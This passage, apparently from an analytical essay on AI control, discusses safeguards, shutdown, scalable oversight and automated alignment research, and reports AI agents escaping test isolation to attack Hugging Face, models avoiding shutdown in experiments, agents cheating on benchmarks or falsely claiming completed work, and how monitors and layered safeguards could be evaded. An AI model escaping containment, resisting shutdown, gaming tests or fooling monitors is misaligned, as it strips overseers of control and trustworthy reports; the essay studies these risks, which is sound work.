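The first premise is true of only some results. A woman who has not decided what to cook for dinner does not know what she will choose, but if there is no fish in the house, she knows she will not cook fish. Similarly, a system could be certain that its actions will stay within limits enforced by its design without knowing which action it will take. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for alignment, which depends on what a system decides to do, than for capability control, which depends on what it is able to do.

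Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument does not rule out predictions that are only probable. People can often be fairly confident, for example, that they will choose not to have ice cream tonight. But when everyone's life is at stake, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want proof that the chance of error is within a stated margin, and they know of no way to get it for general AI. They also cite the good regulator theorem, according to which anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, and infer that an overseer would need to be about as complex as the AI it controls. This inference is doubtful, because a thermostat controls a room's temperature with an extremely crude model of the room.

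### What is left of the existence assumption

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, combines five arguments against complete control:

- Some orders, such as an order to disobey, are impossible to follow.
- Nobody can reduce morality to a complete set of rules.
- An AI system may resist correction.
- A formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.
- No algorithm can solve the containment problem of Alfonseca and colleagues.

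These arguments vary in strength. The last two rest on theorems. The argument about orders repeats Yampolskiy's paradox and is no stronger here. The claims about morality and correction may be right, but they describe difficulties that researchers might overcome.

Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything a system does and ensure that it is safe in every possible situation. Since this is impossible, Haider recommends managing the risk and accepting "a small but non-zero error rate". None of the theorems establishes whether anyone could make that rate small enough for a superintelligence.

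Whether the theorems undermine the existence assumption depends on what counts as a solution. If a solution must correctly classify every possible system as safe or unsafe, none exists, and the 0.8 probability in the earlier illustration should be zero. The theorems do not rule out a single design with proven limits, or good evidence that a particular system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. But developers cannot count on building any powerful system they like and then using a general test that always tells them whether it is safe. Developers who want a proof would have to design the system so that they can check it, and today's large neural networks are not designed that way.

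## Whether safeguards can hold a system more capable than its overseers

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe have to restrict it, watch it, or be ready to switch it off. In the earlier formula, h is the chance that these measures hold without a solution to the control problem. Each measure depends on people having some advantage over the system, such as understanding what it is doing, and a superintelligence might take that advantage away.

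### Isolation and limited access

Isolation keeps a system on computers that are cut off from the rest of the world. It works only if the system can't find a flaw that lets it out, and nearly all software has unnoticed flaws. Engineers have to fix every flaw that would let the system out, but the system may need to find only one. Engineers can expect to stay ahead while they are better than the system at finding flaws. Once the system is better, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that only it can find.

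Even a perfectly contained superintelligence must be able to send out answers, because it would otherwise be useless. If it designs a drug, the chemists who make it and the doctors who prescribe it may not understand everything the drug does. The system could also persuade the people who read its answers to let it out, as Yudkowsky did when he played the AI in his first two AI-box games. Developers could limit it to yes-or-no answers, but they would then lose most of the benefits they built it for.

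Limits on tools and access are a milder form of isolation. For example, a developer may let an AI agent read files but not send email. The developer has to know which permissions are dangerous, alone or in combination. This gets harder as systems improve, because a more capable system can do more with the same permission. A weak system that reads a company's email can summarise it, but a stronger one can also work out whom to blackmail. Companies also have a reason to grant more access, since an agent that can pay bills and write software is worth more than one that can only give advice.

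### Tripwires and monitoring

A tripwire is a condition that stops a system automatically or summons somebody who can stop it. People have to choose the condition beforehand, which requires them to foresee what danger will look like. If the tripwire summons somebody, that person also has to respond in time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set up alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A system that worked 1,000 times as fast as people could fit about three weeks of work into those 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the wait.

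False alarms make tripwires harder to use. If agents take a million actions a day and the tripwire wrongly goes off for one in 10,000, staff have to deal with 100 false alarms daily. They can make the tripwire less sensitive, but a system that knows roughly where the limit is can then do more harm while staying below it.

A person or another AI system can monitor a system's actions, but the reviewer has to be able to recognise a harmful one. A club player who sees a chess program give up its queen may not know whether this is a blunder or the start of a winning attack. AI agents also do far too much for people to review, so developers use other AI systems as monitors. A monitor much weaker than the system may not be able to tell whether an action is harmful, and people who use a stronger monitor have to trust that monitor instead of the system.

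Investigators have already relied on an AI agent whose honesty they could not confirm. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to review. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they relied heavily on AI agents to do it, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said they did not believe this agent had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm it.

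Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this too. The reasoning may reveal a plan before the system carries it out, which a record of past actions cannot do. OpenAI found that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the method can work, though OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for when it ran the check.

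Reading a system's written reasoning helps only if it is honest and people or monitors can follow it. A capable system may solve a problem without writing down the important steps, or write them in a shorthand that nobody else understands. If developers punish a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI has said that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its reasoning. If later models become even harder to monitor this way, one of the most useful safeguards for current systems will be much less useful for a superintelligence.

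### Switching a system off

Even shutdown, which seems the simplest safeguard, works only if people notice that something is wrong, can reach every machine the system runs on, and are willing to do without it. A system that had copied itself to other computers would survive the loss of one data centre. If hospitals and banks had come to depend on it, switching it off would itself do harm, and people might hesitate for too long.

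People also need the system not to stop them. The shutdown problem is how to design a system that lets people switch it off but otherwise does its work well. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers the cases that matter most, in which a system's actions would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Designers would need to build an agent that:

- shuts down in such a case when people ask it to
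- does not try to prevent them from asking
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The last requirement rules out easy answers, such as a machine that never does anything. Many arguments that AI threatens human survival assume that meeting all three requirements is difficult. Thorstad's June 2026 paper examines four leading arguments for this assumption and finds that none establishes it.

One of these arguments is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it while it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not care about survival for its own sake. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying on would then help with some of its goals and harm others. He adds that a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent with those goals would have a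 reason to let people prevent one. This is true of goals that involve people, but an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi could do so without people.

Another argument relies on experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and carried on between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. With the strongest wording, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later reduced the rate to zero in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

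Thorstad thinks the models were mostly confused about what people wanted, and he points out that nothing terrible would have happened if they had carried on. Both points are fair, but the researchers tried several versions of their instructions before finding ones that worked, which they could do only because the early failures were harmless. People who needed to shut down a superintelligence might not be able to try again with different wording.

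### When a request to stop changes an agent's mind

Thorstad also examines two mathematical arguments. In one, the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can make it more or less likely that someone presses its off button. Suppose the agent values staying on at U and being off at P, and that someone presses the button with probability p. The agent then expects

(1 − p)U + pP

If U is 10 and P is 2, this comes to 9.2 when p is 0.1 and 2.8 when p is 0.9. The agent therefore tries to keep p low. Thornley proves a more general version of this result that requires only fairly ordinary assumptions about the agent's preferences.

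Thorstad answers that the calculation leaves out the request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down likewise gives an agent new information, because people would probably not make one unless they feared a disaster. The agent might then lower U from 10 to −50. It would now expect −44.8 when p is 0.1 and −3.2 when p is 0.9, so it would want someone to press the button.

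This answer works only if the agent cares about the disaster that people fear. An agent indifferent to human survival would have no reason to lower U when it learned that people were in danger. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume such indifference, but says they would have to defend the assumption. This is a reasonable criticism of their argument. But someone who wants to rely on shutdown as a fallback would have to defend the assumption that the system does care, and a fallback is for cases in which nobody can show that the system is aligned.

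In the other mathematical argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those sets favour carrying on, so the agent probably will. Thorstad objects that training teaches models general ideas that they apply to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training never mentioned albino snakes. His objection is convincing, but it leaves open whether a model has learned the idea that people intended.

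He also warns that fear of shutdown resistance can lead researchers to accept a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between a long run and a short one, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Such an agent chooses each available length equally often. In a simple game where a long run yields 100 coins and a short run yields one, it collects 50.5 on average, whereas an ordinary agent would collect 100. That loss might be worth accepting for a superintelligence, but a developer in a race with others may not accept it.

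Thorstad shows that resistance to shutdown is less certain than many people assume. This weakens the claim that disaster is nearly inevitable, and is a reason not to put h close to zero based on these arguments alone. It gives much less support for putting h close to one.

### What happened to safeguards in 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented failure of current safeguards. OpenAI had isolated the agents it was testing from the internet, and many of them from one another, but they got past both restrictions and then attacked other companies' systems. Several people and monitoring tools detected signs of trouble, according to OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds Hugging Face's account.

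| Date | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI | Staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face caught and contained the attack | It told the public and the police, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
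| 19 July | A security alert went off at OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face the next day |

Other companies had similar failures. Axios reports that both Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during tests.

On the reassuring interpretation, the failures happened because developers had not used the safeguards they already had. OpenAI ran its tests without many of the protections it gives to customers, and without monitoring the models' written reasoning. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests, strengthened its isolation, and paused some training while it did this work.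 On this view, people found and corrected mistakes, as engineers have done to make other technologies safer.

The escape can be read as worrying because these agents were well below superintelligence and still got out of isolation that OpenAI had tested. Another company contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it, about seven weeks after an OpenAI team saw the first signs. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if it is the only response, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to train models that aren't inclined to cheat, which means relying on alignment.

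Both interpretations fit the facts. The incidents are fairly weak evidence that nobody could contain current agents, since OpenAI had left so many protections off. They are stronger evidence that developers make mistakes with safeguards and miss warnings, and a fallback has to work despite ordinary mistakes. A hundredfold improvement may also be too small when there are many agents. If one unprotected agent in ten would attack other systems, about one protected agent in a thousand still would, and OpenAI's tests involved more than a thousand agents.

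People could also find and study the failures because the agents did little to hide. The agents caused an outage on 4 July and left tens of thousands of messages behind. A superintelligence trying to avoid correction would have good reason to hide its activity better.

### Several safeguards at once

Developers can use several safeguards together, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose there are five layers, each of which misses 10 per cent of failures. If the layers are independent, which means that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all five miss the same failure is

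0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Five rather poor safeguards would together make a very good one.

Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a fault that defeats all five at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An example is a power cut that disables a building's cameras, alarms and electric locks. The combined miss rate is now

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.02

The combined rate is now about 2 per cent, roughly 2,000 times what it was before. Better layers would hardly help, because nearly all of that rate comes from the shared fault. If each layer missed only 1 per cent of failures instead of 10 per cent, the rate would still be about 2 per cent.

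The Hugging Face incident involved faults that each affected more than one safeguard. OpenAI's decision to run the tests with reduced safeguards removed several layers of protection at once. Axios reports that the agents later gained access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure, where they could read credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. The failure of isolation therefore also put monitoring at risk.

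A superintelligence could itself cause several safeguards to fail together. Isolation, tripwires and monitoring all depend on people foreseeing roughly what the system might try, so a plan that nobody could foresee might get past all three. It is also a poor assumption that safeguards will fail independently when facing an intelligent opponent, because the opponent, unlike a chance fault, can search for weaknesses that line up across several layers.

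Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether techniques for aligning AI fail under the same conditions. They chose seven:

- Human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the ones they prefer.
- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
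- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as dishonesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the result.

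They then judged which of these could fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept a loss of performance or extra cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
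| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

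Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they share five of the seven conditions. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because they share only the last condition, though nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

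Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on their own judgement rather than on experiments, and they do not estimate how likely each condition is. In the text they are less confident about iterated amplification than their table suggests, because they think it may be vulnerable to deception and collusion. They leave out isolation and monitoring, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from training. That difference is a good reason to combine them with alignment training, provided that a single mistake or intrusion cannot disable all the safeguards.

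### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the attempt to help people, or AI systems they trust, to judge work they could not reliably check alone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well it works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini":

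- In Debate, the Guard judges which of two debaters is right.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard checks a program for a fault that the Houdini may have hidden in it.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and another model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11. Each model had a rating for general ability and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. They fitted lines to these ratings and used them to project how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability.

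| Game | Projected success of oversight | How skill changed with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent | Judges improved, and debaters did not |
| Mafia | 13.5 per cent | Both sides improved, the villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 per cent | Both sides improved, the Houdini faster |
| Wargames | 9.4 per cent | The Guard improved, and the Houdini hardly did |

The success rate for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge could get 50 per cent right by tossing a coin. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. For comparison, American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

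These projections already allow for oversight in stages, with each trusted model overseeing the next, as in the chain of handovers that Leike and Garriga-Alonso have in mind. Suppose the Houdini is 800 points ahead of the Guard in general ability, and skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the Guard would have a 400-point advantage in the game if the two were equally able. In a single stage, the Houdini is then 400 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 9 per cent of the time. With four stages of 200 points each, the Guard wins each stage 76 per cent of the time and all four 33 per cent of the time. With eight stages of 100 points each, it wins all eight only 27 per cent of the time, because there are more chances to fail. Extra stages help up to a point, but if the game favours the Houdini when both sides are equally able, a single stage is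 best.

Real oversight could do better or worse than it did in these games. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and they were playing a role as instructed. Outside the games, guards may have advantages such as being able to inspect a model's internal workings. More capable models were also no better than weaker ones at hiding a fault in a program, though they were better at making a fault that worked. On the other hand, the hidden faults were simpler than real ones, and the experiment did not allow for the possibility that two debaters might work together to fool the judge.

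A more encouraging result comes from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The method combines objections from several weaker overseers and adjusts how cautious the agent has to be according to how often it has broken the rules. With a target violation rate of 10 per cent, a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave did so 9.7 per cent of the time on programming tasks. In a set of text adventure games, the violation rate was 10.9 per cent. Weaker overseers can therefore hold a stronger system close to a chosen rate of failure, at least when they learn about each violation soon afterwards. But the method needs violations to learn from, and the paper acknowledges that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. If a single violation could be fatal, a 10 per cent rate is useless, and any adjustment would come too late.

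### Physical limits and delays

Even a superintelligence would need electricity, chips and time. It could not speed up a slow chemical reaction just by thinking harder, and before it could replace the people who run power stations and chip factories, it would have to build machines that could do their work. Its overseers might notice these preparations and stop them. They would also start with control of the buildings, the power supply and the computers, which is a large advantage even against a more intelligent opponent.

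But these limits apply mainly to projects that need new physical equipment. Software can copy itself in minutes, and a system can pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Delay also helps only if people know they need to act. A system could do useful work for years and do nothing suspicious until it no longer depended on people.

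The time it takes to carry out research could also slow a system that improves itself. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which, without delays, capability becomes infinite on a finite date. This no longer happens if improvements take one to three months to contribute to further progress, because growth then depends partly on what the system could do months earlier. Capability can still grow extremely fast, since its logarithm grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubled at each step, a tenfold improvement would become hundredfold, then ten-thousandfold, then hundred-millionfold.

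The same model assumes that oversight improves as people or AI systems work on it. Preventing capability from becoming infinite does not ensure that oversight keeps up. Whether oversight keeps up also depends on how much work goes into it, how much each extra worker adds, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recommends measuring the last two as well as the budget.

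Physical limits are therefore most useful when safeguards have to hold only until researchers find a solution. In the earlier illustration, this was the largest group of cases without a working solution. A delay of a few months or years could give researchers enough time to find one. If no solution exists, the safeguards still have to hold after the delay ends.

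## Whether alignment research can deliver in time

Safeguards that give researchers a few more years are useful only if the researchers can finish their work in that time. AI systems now help with alignment research, but they also help with capability research, which brings superintelligence closer. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs 30 years of work at today's pace and superintelligence needs 10. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes 6 years and superintelligence takes 2. The gap shrinks from 20 years to 4, but superintelligence still arrives first.

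To finish within those 2 years, alignment research would have to go 15 times as fast as it does today. Otherwise, capability work would have to wait another 4 years.

| Speed-up of capability research | Years until superintelligence | Speed-up that alignment research needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 times |
| 2 times | 5 | 6 times |
| 5 times | 2 | 15 times |
| 10 times | 1 | 30 times |

If alignment starts with three times as much work as capability research, it needs three times the speed-up to finish at the same time. Someone who thinks alignment needs only 5 years of work, and capability research more, would expect alignment to finish first without any help. Nobody knows the real figures, and no speed-up helps if alignment has no solution.

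The parts of the work that AI cannot do also limit the overall speed-up, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If alignment research would take 30 years at today's pace and people have to do a tenth of it themselves, that tenth takes 3 years even if AI does the rest instantly. To finish in 2 years, people could do at most a fifteenth of the work.

### Ten faults that AI agents could reduce

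Some of the best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten common faults in language models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). These models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

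Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five standard tests and posted the result for all five agents to see before they tried again.

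The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so an agent could not do well by fixing one symptom and ignoring the rest. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 33 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

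The agents made progress on all ten faults. Models improved with their top methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In automated audits similar to Leike's, the improved models did better on almost every fault. An agent that had only learned to pass the visible tests would probably have failed these hidden ones.

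For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the agents could keep trying while the human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to surpass the best human idea.

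The agents' reported score is also the best of about 150 methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one would score about 5 points too high. The hidden tests reduce this problem, because luck on one test does not usually carry over to another.

The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, which may be a side effect of some of the improvement. The methods still passed the check on general ability because it reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company might not want a model that lies less if it also follows customers' instructions less well.

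Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the plan of aligning only the next system. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought the early version to 65 per cent on an alignment audit, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

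A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents could make progress because people already knew about the faults and had built tests for them. A fault that nobody has noticed has no test, so the agents would have no result to improve.

Harder faults might also take longer to test. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, one trial takes 144 times as long as the experiment's 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

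They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some copied the style of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these methods was included in the reported results. However, the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitors found.

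### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could give developers false confidence even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The paper considers a plan much like Leike's, in which each generation of agents helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next. The assessment estimates the chance that the new system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, and developers deploy the system if the chance looks low enough.

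Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that researchers will wrongly believe they have found a way to align the next system than that they will fail to find one and know it. In the earlier formula, this false belief is a failure to recognise whether a solution works.

The risk comes from hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a much larger one, which a whole field could get wrong for years. Writing a mathematical proof is not hard to supervise in this sense, because experts can check each step. Neither is spotting a bus in a photograph, because people do it well even if they cannot write down the rules.

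An assessment can be wrong because an individual result is wrong. Developers cannot safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they measure something else, such as how honestly it answers test questions, and then have to judge what the measurement means. An agent that learns from human approval will tend to produce research that looks right to its reviewers, and the remaining errors will be those that reviewers tend to miss.

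Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Current models also make cruder errors. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time. Testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

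People can combine sound results badly. Suppose developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system is scheming. They then read ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption, and that a scheming system would then pass as easily as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent, roughly 90 times as high as it would be without the possibility of a shared flaw. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly change it. This is the same problem as a common-cause failure in a set of safeguards, but it affects the evidence.

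Automated research could make such links more common. Copies of one model have the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. They can also produce far more papers than people can read, which makes the links harder to find.

In most sciences, later work corrects errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a mistaken safety assessment of a superintelligence could use up what Bostrom thought would be people's only chance to solve the control problem.

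Bowkis and colleagues accept that this argument is much weaker for current systems, whose misalignment is often easy to catch. They do not estimate how often automated assessments would be wrong. Their argument is mainly a reason not to assume that a method that has worked on many weak systems will work on the first dangerous one.

One of two proposed remedies is to train agents on tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people cannot. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But people would have to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill had carried over. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the hard task directly.

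Scalable oversight, the other remedy, could supply that better way by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions would still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to a particular kind of danger. Existing methods also do not combine linked answers well. A juror who carefully questions ten witnesses separately may still be misled if she does not know that they agreed on their story beforehand.

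Researchers can study both remedies on questions whose answers experts know but other people find hard to judge. If a remedy helps non-experts reach the right answers, that is some reason to trust it when there are no experts to ask.

### Which alignment research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can check a large part of alignment research. His April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people judge it.

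| How people judge the work | An example from alignment |
|---|---|
| They see whether a number improves | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| They run experiments or check the mathematics | Finding out whether punishing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes the bad behaviour or hides it |
| They mostly have to think and argue | Deciding whether a safety case has overlooked a kind of danger |

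The Anthropic experiment belongs in the top row. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about the middle row, which he compares to physics and biology. People have a good record of judging work in those fields, and alignment researchers can run their experiments at computer speed. He is most worried about the bottom row, which he calls conceptual research. Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries without settling them.

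He thinks automated experimenters could help here too, by testing ways to check conceptual work. For instance, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory well, can use the model to reproduce those results. This would be useful evidence, but somebody would still have to judge whether a method that works for string theory also works for a safety case.

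Finding flaws in a safety case is also different from showing that it has none. An expert can often check whether a flaw reported by an AI system is real, but if the system reports no flaws, she has to trust that it looked in all the right places.

Like Leike, Carlsmith aims for an automated researcher that people can trust. He thinks this is probably much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, but warns that developers who had one might still not give it enough time or computing power.

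Capability research may also be easier to automate, because more of it falls in the top row and mistakes usually do less harm. If a training run fails, developers can try again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern that rewarding AI systems in training for answers a computer can check may make them better at capability research than at alignment research. In the timing calculation, capability research would then speed up more than alignment research.

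Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a simple score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the characters, or "personas", that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

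The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but neither paper was good enough. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the authors had started with, but gave them up after small, weak tests. The agent that studied personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Each agent used less than half of its budget for running the model.

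AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended the final drafts in the agents' own review process. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The expert reviewer called this "a huge leap". He could see the mistake easily because he had spent months on the question, but nobody would have that advantage with a new alignment problem.

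Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents readily gave up attractive claims that their experiments did not support. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, but developers have released stronger models since. Still, the Anthropic agents succeeded with the same underlying model, so the task itself probably explains much of the difference.

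*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) also found that people were still very important, especially in coming up with ideas. It studied agents that create benchmarks, a task that Chen and colleagues left to people. It also found that current agents were not good enough at finding where an agent had cheated to get a high score.

### Which hard parts researchers have met

In late 2025, Evan Hubinger did not see the good behaviour of current models as strong evidence about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he revisited the reasons people had expected alignment to be hard and asked which of them researchers had encountered. He had put rough probabilities on three of these reasons in early 2024.

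| Possible source of trouble | His 2024 estimate that it would be catastrophic | What researchers had seen by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge the work of a system smarter than they are | None given | Not yet, because people could still understand what models did |
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned system by itself | 5–10 per cent | Little sign of it, so he lowered his estimate to 1–5 per cent |
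| Further training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15 per cent | An easy version, in which the bad behaviour was obvious |
| Training on long real-world tasks produces a system that seeks power | 20–25 per cent | Hardly any, because developers had done little of this training |

The misaligned characters that researchers had seen were easy to recognise because they wrote down their bad intentions and did melodramatic things such as blackmail. Hubinger expects more capable models to produce subtler ones. A weak model can imitate a film villain but cannot convincingly imitate a superintelligence, so training is unlikely to favour that character. A stronger model could imitate one convincingly, and might be much better at hiding what it wanted.

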